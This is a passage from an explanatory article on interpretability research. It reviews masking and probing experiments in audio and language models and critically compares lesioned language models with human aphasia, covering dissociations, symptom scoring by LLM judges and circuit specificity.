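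For example, the researchers used speech alone to find a "healthy" mask in the model Kimi-Audio. When they tested it on transcripts, it raised the average probability of "impaired" by 0.164. Random masks had a mean effect of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.055, which gives t = 2.96 and p ≈ 0.008.

The test assumes that the effects of the random masks roughly follow a bell curve. Ranking the real mask among the random ones would avoid this assumption, but the lowest possible p-value would then be 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for 24 masks. Counting each recording as separate evidence would also be a mistake. When Zhao and colleagues tested the random masks this way, between 75% and 95% of the masks were significant, because any two masks have at least slightly different effects on the same recordings.

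Seven of the 24 masks passed, in three of the five models. One of them changed Kimi-Audio's answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers the model had judged correctly, compared with 16% for random masks. Results from the image networks suggest that masking highly active neurons might do more damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also compared the eight strongest masks with sets of equally active neurons. Six of the eight passed this stricter test. Three of the four strongest masks also worked on PROCESS-2, a separate collection of recordings.

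These masks mostly changed the model's leaning towards one answer. For the four strongest masks, adding the same constant to every speaker's log-odds explains between 61% and 91% of the mean squared change, and the order of the speakers from least to most impaired stayed largely the same. The neurons are therefore more likely to help set how readily the model says "impaired" than to store the signs of impairment. A researcher who saw only that 88% of the answers had flipped could easily conclude the reverse. Similarly, in the experiment with Gemma, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false".

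The decoding results were very different. Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of the selected neurons and measured their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But classifiers trained on random neurons did nearly as well, and one that used only the words and word pairs in the transcripts reached 0.91. The selected neurons had a clear average advantage only in very small sets (an AUC difference of 0.118 with eight neurons), and no single comparison remained significant after correction. Probing large sets of neurons would therefore not have identified the ones that controlled the answer.

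A mask's effect comes from its neurons as a set. When the researchers doubled the size of Kimi-Audio's strongest mask, its effect on the probability of "impaired" fell from 0.267 to 0.064, probably because the added neurons had the opposite effect.

### Four possible outcomes

| Can a probe read the property? | Does masking do harm? | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Broad parts of speech in BERT | The network uses something in these units that goes along with the property |
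| Yes | No | Phrase boundaries in BERT | The network can do this task without these units |
| No | Yes | Parts of an image network that affect its count of objects, although a probe reads the count poorly | The output depends on these units, for a reason the probe can't identify |
| No | No | Groups in AlexNet that respond about equally to a class and to everything else | These units probably have little to do with the property |

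A network may not use a property even when a probe can read it from a unit and masking that unit does harm. The unit might hold both the subject's number, which the decoder doesn't use, and the length of the sentence, which it does. The errors can help to separate the two, because losing number, unlike losing length, should cause failures where the answer depends on number. Patching in the unit's value from a sentence that differs only in number tests this more directly.

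If masking units does no harm, other units may hold a copy of the information, or the replacement values may have been close to the natural ones. The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues tentatively explain their phrase-boundary result. In one of Jiang's runs, a cleaner case, the model had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The information could still have survived in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

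If masking a unit does harm but a probe fails to predict the property from it, the probe may be too simple or may have been given too few units. Each unit of the XOR decoder, on its own, predicts grammaticality only at chance, although zeroing one causes errors on half of the sentences. The unit may also have the same value on every input, which gives a probe nothing to learn from. Zeroing such a unit may still do harm, but replacing it with its mean does not.

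Negative results from both the probe and masking are the weakest evidence of the four combinations, because each test can miss something. For example, both would miss a backup that is inactive while the main part works, unless the researcher masked the main part first.

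## Comparing the errors of damaged language models

Comparing errors after masking is harder in a whole language model than in a small latent layer. Researchers must choose which of the model's billion or more weights to mask, and because the model answers in free text, they must also classify the mistakes in its answers. Neuropsychologists face similar problems when they study people with brain damage, and several recent studies of language models borrow their methods.

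### Single and double dissociations

Aphasia is the loss of some language ability after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak with effort and leave out grammatical words, but understand speech fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. These patterns suggest that the brain handles grammar and meaning partly in different places.

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage in one place impairs grammar but spares vocabulary. This is weak evidence that the two are separate functions, because grammar may be harder, so that any damage affects it first. A double dissociation adds a second kind of damage that impairs vocabulary but spares grammar. The table shows how many points of accuracy a language model loses under each of three imaginary masks.

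| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on grammar | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Loss on vocabulary | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Masks 1 and 2 both harm grammar three times as much as vocabulary, so mask 2 could just be a weaker version of mask 1. Masks 1 and 3 show a double dissociation, because mask 1 harms grammar more than mask 3 does but harms vocabulary less. A difference in strength can't explain this, because the stronger mask would do more harm to both.

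A double dissociation, like a low kappa between two equally accurate masked models, shows that two masks did different damage, but it doesn't prove that the network has separate modules. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage to a small network without separate modules could produce opposite deficits.

### Damaging one matrix at a time

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five language models of about a billion weights each: two versions of Llama 3.2, two of OLMo 2 and one of Gemma 3. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which uses four matrices of weights. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately using three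 matrices, called gate, up and down.

Each mask covered one matrix W in one layer and zeroed weights instead of activations:

W̃ = W ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. The severity s was 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

At 100%, several of these masks are the same mask. For an input x, the feed-forward part computes

W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

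where σ is a fixed curve with σ(0) = 0. If any one of the three matrices is all zeros, the output is zero. Zeroing the value or the output matrix likewise removes the attention part's whole output, and zeroing the query or the key matrix makes the model attend equally to every position it can see. The seven masks therefore amount to only three different ones per layer. In one of Roll and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the results for gate and up at 100% are indeed identical to the last digit.

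Roll and colleagues observe that query and key masks have similar effects, as do value and output masks, and they tentatively relate this to the matrices' functions. At full severity, the similarity follows from the arithmetic alone. Any difference between gate, up and down masks in the same layer must come from the partial masks.

### Scoring free text for symptoms

The researchers classified the damaged models' mistakes with a test from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a clinical test for aphasia to written text. The tasks include describing one's first job, answering questions such as "Are babies watched by babysitters?", picking out which of six words names an animal with a mane, and repeating words and sentences exactly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, reads each answer and marks 21 symptoms as present or absent, including unclear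 meaning, missing function words, false starts, made-up words and getting stuck on a phrase. The damaged models produced 112,426 scored answers.

Experts find these symptoms hard to identify too. Five speech-language pathologists marked 561 texts from patients and damaged models, and at least two of them marked each of 82 texts. With each symptom weighted by how often it occurred, average kappa was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority. The unweighted averages, 0.061 and 0.794, would make Gemini look far more reliable than the experts because some symptoms never occurred in the 82 texts. Gemini received a perfect score for never reporting them, while the experts received 0 or no score. Gemini may be about as good as an expert, but both are unreliable on single answers.

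### How far apart the two profiles are

A symptom profile lists the share of answers that show each symptom. Roll and colleagues compared profiles only within the same layer of the same model at the same severity. The five models have 90 layers in total, which at four severities makes 360 such groups, or strata. The distance between the two kinds of damage is

δ = ‖ (1/360) Σₛ (fₛ − aₛ) ‖,

where fₛ and aₛ are the average profiles after feed-forward and attention masks in stratum *s*, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

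The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 5.66. A distance can't be negative, so the interval would lie above 0 even if the two kinds of damage had the same effects. A test that randomly swaps the labels "attention" and "feed-forward" within strata gives better evidence. The swaps rarely produced a distance as large as the real one (p = 0.0004). However, layers of one model are not independent of each other. Counting each model as one observation instead gives p = 0.091, although all five models differed in the same direction.

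The effect is small for any single mask, about as large as the effect of one step in severity (3.68 points). When a classifier used one profile to predict whether a mask was applied to attention or the feed-forward part of an unfamiliar model, it was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The profiles also don't clearly show a double dissociation. The eight symptoms that differed most between the two kinds of mask were all more common with feed-forward masks. The largest differences were in unclear meaning (2.72 points) and off-topic answers (1.36). Only the differences in unclear meaning and false starts remained significant after correction for testing 21 symptoms. Roll and colleagues conclude that attention damage disproportionately affects fluency and sound-like errors, but feed-forward masks caused more false starts, which are a fluency symptom. Attention masks caused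 more repetition and jargon after the researchers adjusted for the length and variety of the answers. This result is hard to interpret because a repetitive answer has little variety by definition.

### Making the damage equal

If feed-forward masks simply do more harm than attention masks, they will raise the rates of many symptoms at once. They did cause slightly more symptoms per answer, 1.445 compared with 1.350. Roll and colleagues recalculated the distance in several ways to rule out this and other simple explanations.

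| Comparison | Distance (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 360 strata | 3.73 | 0.0004 |
| 100% severity only | 8.05 | 0.018 |
| Overall symptom rate subtracted | 3.21 | 0.0002 |
| Masks matched by number of symptoms | 4.60 | 0.0002 |
| Masks matched by answer length | 3.25 | 0.016 |
| Repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers left out | 3.20 | 0.0002 |
| Only the 11 most reliably scored symptoms | 1.54 | 0.052 |

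Subtracting each profile's average over the 21 symptoms from its entries, as in the third row, is a weak control for damage strength because it removes only a uniform increase. For example, if three symptoms have rates of 40, 10 and 1%, and stronger damage raises each by a tenth of its value, the increases are 4, 1 and 0.1 points. Subtracting the average increase of 1.7 points still leaves a distance of 2.9 points between two profiles that differ only in strength. Matching masks by the number of symptoms controls for strength better, although the matches were only approximate.

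Masks can also be matched by how much they disturb the model. For two of the models, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the intact and masked models' next-word predictions. They paired each of 96 feed-forward masks with the attention mask in the same layer that had the closest KL divergence. The median pair differed by about 5% in KL divergence, but the paired masks' symptom profiles were 28.3 points apart. Matching by the change in the model's final internal state gave the same distance, and matching by both measures gave 27.2 points.

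These distances are much larger than 3.73, but each compares single masks on 20 prompts, so chance affects them far more than it affects an average over 360 strata. If two masks each independently caused repetition on 40% of prompts and off-topic answers on 40%, chance alone would put their profiles about 22 points apart. The result needs a baseline, such as the distance between two attention masks matched in the same way.

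A smaller test with 75% masks on Gemma suggests that this baseline would be high. Key masks and feed-forward masks were 17.3 points apart on average, while two random draws of the same type of mask were 13.5 points apart. A more direct way to equalise damage would be to adjust the severity of the two masks until they raise the model's perplexity on ordinary text equally, then compare errors over many random draws.

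When Roll and colleagues zeroed the key matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma, its answers became about 90% shorter, whereas zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly changed their length. This shows that the key matrices matter more than typical weights, but it does not show that losing them causes a distinctive kind of error. The symptom scores barely reflected the collapse, since 80% of the very short answers had at least one symptom, compared with 83% of answers after random damage.

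### A second scorer

Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, rescored 300 of the answers for ten symptoms and agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of its judgements, but kappa was only 0.455. These figures imply that the two models would have agreed on about 88% of judgements by chance, because most symptoms are absent from most answers.

On a balanced set of answers, the two scorers found similar distances between key and feed-forward masks (9.86 points for Gemma 4 and 9.16 for Gemini), but they disagreed about which symptoms accounted for the distance. The cosine similarity between their lists of differences was −0.38, so when Gemini found a symptom more often after feed-forward damage, Gemma 4 tended to find it less often. A third scorer, from the Qwen family, agreed with Gemini barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.026).

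The two kinds of damage also differed on simple text statistics that need no scorer, such as the share of characters that are letters and the share of words that are unique (p < 0.0003). There is therefore fairly good evidence that attention and feed-forward masks change the text in different ways, but poor evidence about which symptoms each one causes. Tests with fixed wrong answers, such as Blackbird Language Matrices, avoid this problem.

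### Damaged models and human patients

Roll and colleagues also had Gemini score 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. The speakers either had one of five types of aphasia or were healthy. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human responses and 14.4% of the models' answers. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human responses but only 0.3% of the models' answers, while repetitive answers were far more common from the models (43.4% against 10.9%). Symptoms also tended to occur together in people. Of 306 texts from patients, 50 fitted the description of a classical type of aphasia, while none of 255 texts from damaged models did.

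A narrower comparison uses only stories told by people with aphasia and the models' longer answers. It is more informative because it includes intact models. The table gives the average rate, in percent, of a symptom in each category.

| Category | People with aphasia | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
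| Sounds | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, off-topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

Damage hardly changed the models' averages, partly because many of the masks were mild or covered late layers, where masking had almost no effect. Most of the gap between patients and damaged models therefore existed before any masking. The models always chose the most likely next word, a setting that encourages repetition. A fairer test would compare the difference between patients and healthy speakers with the difference between damaged and intact models.

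Roll and colleagues infer that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised rather than on the structure of language itself. That may be true, but a comparison with nearly intact models is weak support for it. Roll and colleagues also found that profiles after key masks were similar to those of people with anomic aphasia, who have trouble finding words (cosine similarity 0.81). But these profiles were also fairly similar to those of healthy speakers (0.70), so the resemblance is not specific to aphasia.

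Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, are more optimistic about reproducing particular types of aphasia. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the models' parts by how much they contributed to the training. They then damaged the top 0.5 to 2% of parts in the original models by giving them random weights. The models were OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 alternative feed-forward parts, or experts, and uses eight of them for each word.

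Targeted damage lowered the models' scores on a clinical aphasia test more than random damage of the same size. As the damage grew, the scores for "Broca" and "Wernicke" damage converged in OLMo but moved apart in OLMoE, where "Wernicke" damage lowered the score faster. But this difference is in a single total score, so it could mean only that one mask was stronger. The evidence for different kinds of error is mainly a handful of answers to "How are you today?". After "Broca" damage, for example, OLMoE answered only "Yes". To show a double dissociation, Wang and colleagues would need separate scores for grammar and meaning, with each type of damage lowering a different one more.

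### Units for grammatical agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* describes a narrower test that needs no scorer. The test uses BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs for each. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one with an error. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

For each phenomenon, the researchers ran 500 pairs through a model and recorded the absolute activation of every unit at the last token. They compared the values for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the values. They then masked the 1% of units with the highest t-values and tested the model on the other 500 pairs. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over seven models.

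| Mask | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% set to a mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

At 5%, random masks do nearly as much harm as selected ones, so a large mask is weak evidence of what the selected units do. The average at 1% depends heavily on two models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral lost 12.72, while the other five, including DeepSeek at only 0.76, lost 3.9 on average.

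The last row is a less independent check than it seems. The researchers used one mean, taken over all units in all layers, instead of each unit's own mean. In five of the models this mean was almost exactly zero, so masking with it was practically the same as masking with zero, and the resulting losses had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the mean often differed from zero. The large rise in damage from random masks probably comes from these two models. Roll and colleagues' check with mean weights has the same limitation. The average weight in a matrix is close to zero, so replacing weights with it is almost the same as zeroing them.

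The main finding is that the sets of units for different agreement phenomena overlapped much more than random sets would. Two random sets that each contained 1% of units would share about 1% of their members.

| Phenomena compared | Units shared (%) |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of determiner–noun agreement ("this book", "these books") | 68.9 |
| Two kinds of subject–verb agreement | 40.3 |
| Two kinds of pronoun agreement ("she saw herself") | 23.1 |
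| Agreement phenomena from different groups | 15.3 to 23.2 |
| An agreement phenomenon and another kind of grammar | 5.7 to 8.2 |

The researchers also replaced nouns and verbs with others that made sentences odd but not ungrammatical. The units that responded to these odd words had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. The agreement units overlapped less with the units for other kinds of grammar, so some agreement units may respond to unexpected words in general.

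Shared units also don't establish a shared function. The experiment masked the units for each phenomenon and tested only that phenomenon. To show that subject–verb and pronoun agreement depend on the same units, researchers would have to mask the units for one and test the other, with an unrelated phenomenon as a control. A further search of the models' parts suggests a possible double dissociation, since agreement relied mainly on feed-forward units, while phenomena that link distant words relied more on attention units. If equally strong masks on these two sets of units had opposite effects on the two kinds of phenomena, that would support a distinction between attention and feed-forward damage without relying on clinical symptoms or a scoring model.

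### Testing each circuit on every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes masking the parts selected for each task and measuring the damage on all the tasks. The researchers used five models with 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks, including addition, logic, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part contributed to the right answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit is the set of parts that made this list for at least half of the examples.

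They did this at two scales. At the coarse scale, a part is a whole attention head or a whole feed-forward block. At the fine scale, it is a single neuron in a feed-forward block. A circuit is consistent if it covers most of the parts selected for each example. It is specific if masking it harms its own task more than masking other circuits does. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses when the circuit for task B is masked, the specificity gap of task A is

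Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B.

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's parts that the circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average specificity gap, parts set to zero | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, parts set to their means | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

Coarse circuits were consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. Masking the coarse addition circuit ruined addition, but masking the coarse circuit for another task harmed addition about as much. A researcher who had tested only the addition circuit might have concluded that its parts do arithmetic.

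Part of the contrast comes from the amount of damage. In Gemma 2 2B, the coarse addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks, and in Llama-3.2-3B it contains all 28. A model without its feed-forward blocks can hardly do anything, and if every mask reduces accuracy to near zero, the gap must be near zero too. The random controls should contain as many feed-forward blocks as the circuit, but too few are left outside it. The neuron circuits were much smaller, at about 1% of all neurons in Gemma 2 2B. A comparison at equal damage would show how much of the difference in specificity is due to scale.

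The selection method also matters. With a second way of estimating contributions, the gap was 5.4 points for coarse circuits and 26.8 for neuron circuits. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Unlike masking the other neuron circuits, masking the one for name completion left accuracy on its task unchanged. A follow-up on Gemma 2 2B used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that the features common to most examples encode the sentence template, while the features used to identify the correct name vary between examples. Averaging over examples can therefore select the parts used to detect which task is present without selecting those needed to perform it.

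### How far the analogy with brain damage holds

In some respects, masking is a better experiment than studying brain injuries. Researchers can't choose which tissue a stroke damages, and no two patients have the same injury. With a network, they can mask exactly the same weights twice, undo the damage, and apply many different masks. They can also test both halves of a double dissociation in a single model, using the intact model as the control.

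Terms borrowed from descriptions of patients' speech are less reliable when applied to models. A false start suggests that a patient planned a sentence and abandoned it, but in a model's answer it is only a pattern in the text. The 2025 paper by Roll and colleagues describes the models' deficits as analogous to human syndromes but not homologous, meaning that they look alike but don't have the same origin.

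Researchers may also be masking the wrong parts. The gate, up and down matrices are steps in one calculation, so there is little reason to expect each to have its own linguistic function. The circuit study suggests that whole feed-forward blocks serve many tasks at once. If functions are spread across these parts, masks that follow the boundaries between them will mostly cause mixed symptoms, even in a model that handles grammar and meaning quite separately.

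Larger models are harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, masking a matrix in one layer caused no detectable symptoms. Differences between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when Roll and colleagues masked several layers at once. This could be because other layers compensate for a damaged one, as in the Hydra effect.

The masked models also differ from patients in that they had no chance to adapt to the damage. Patients' brains can reorganise in the months after a stroke, so their symptoms reflect both the damage and the adaptation. For a closer comparison, researchers could retrain each damaged model briefly, with the masked weights held at zero, and score its errors before and after.
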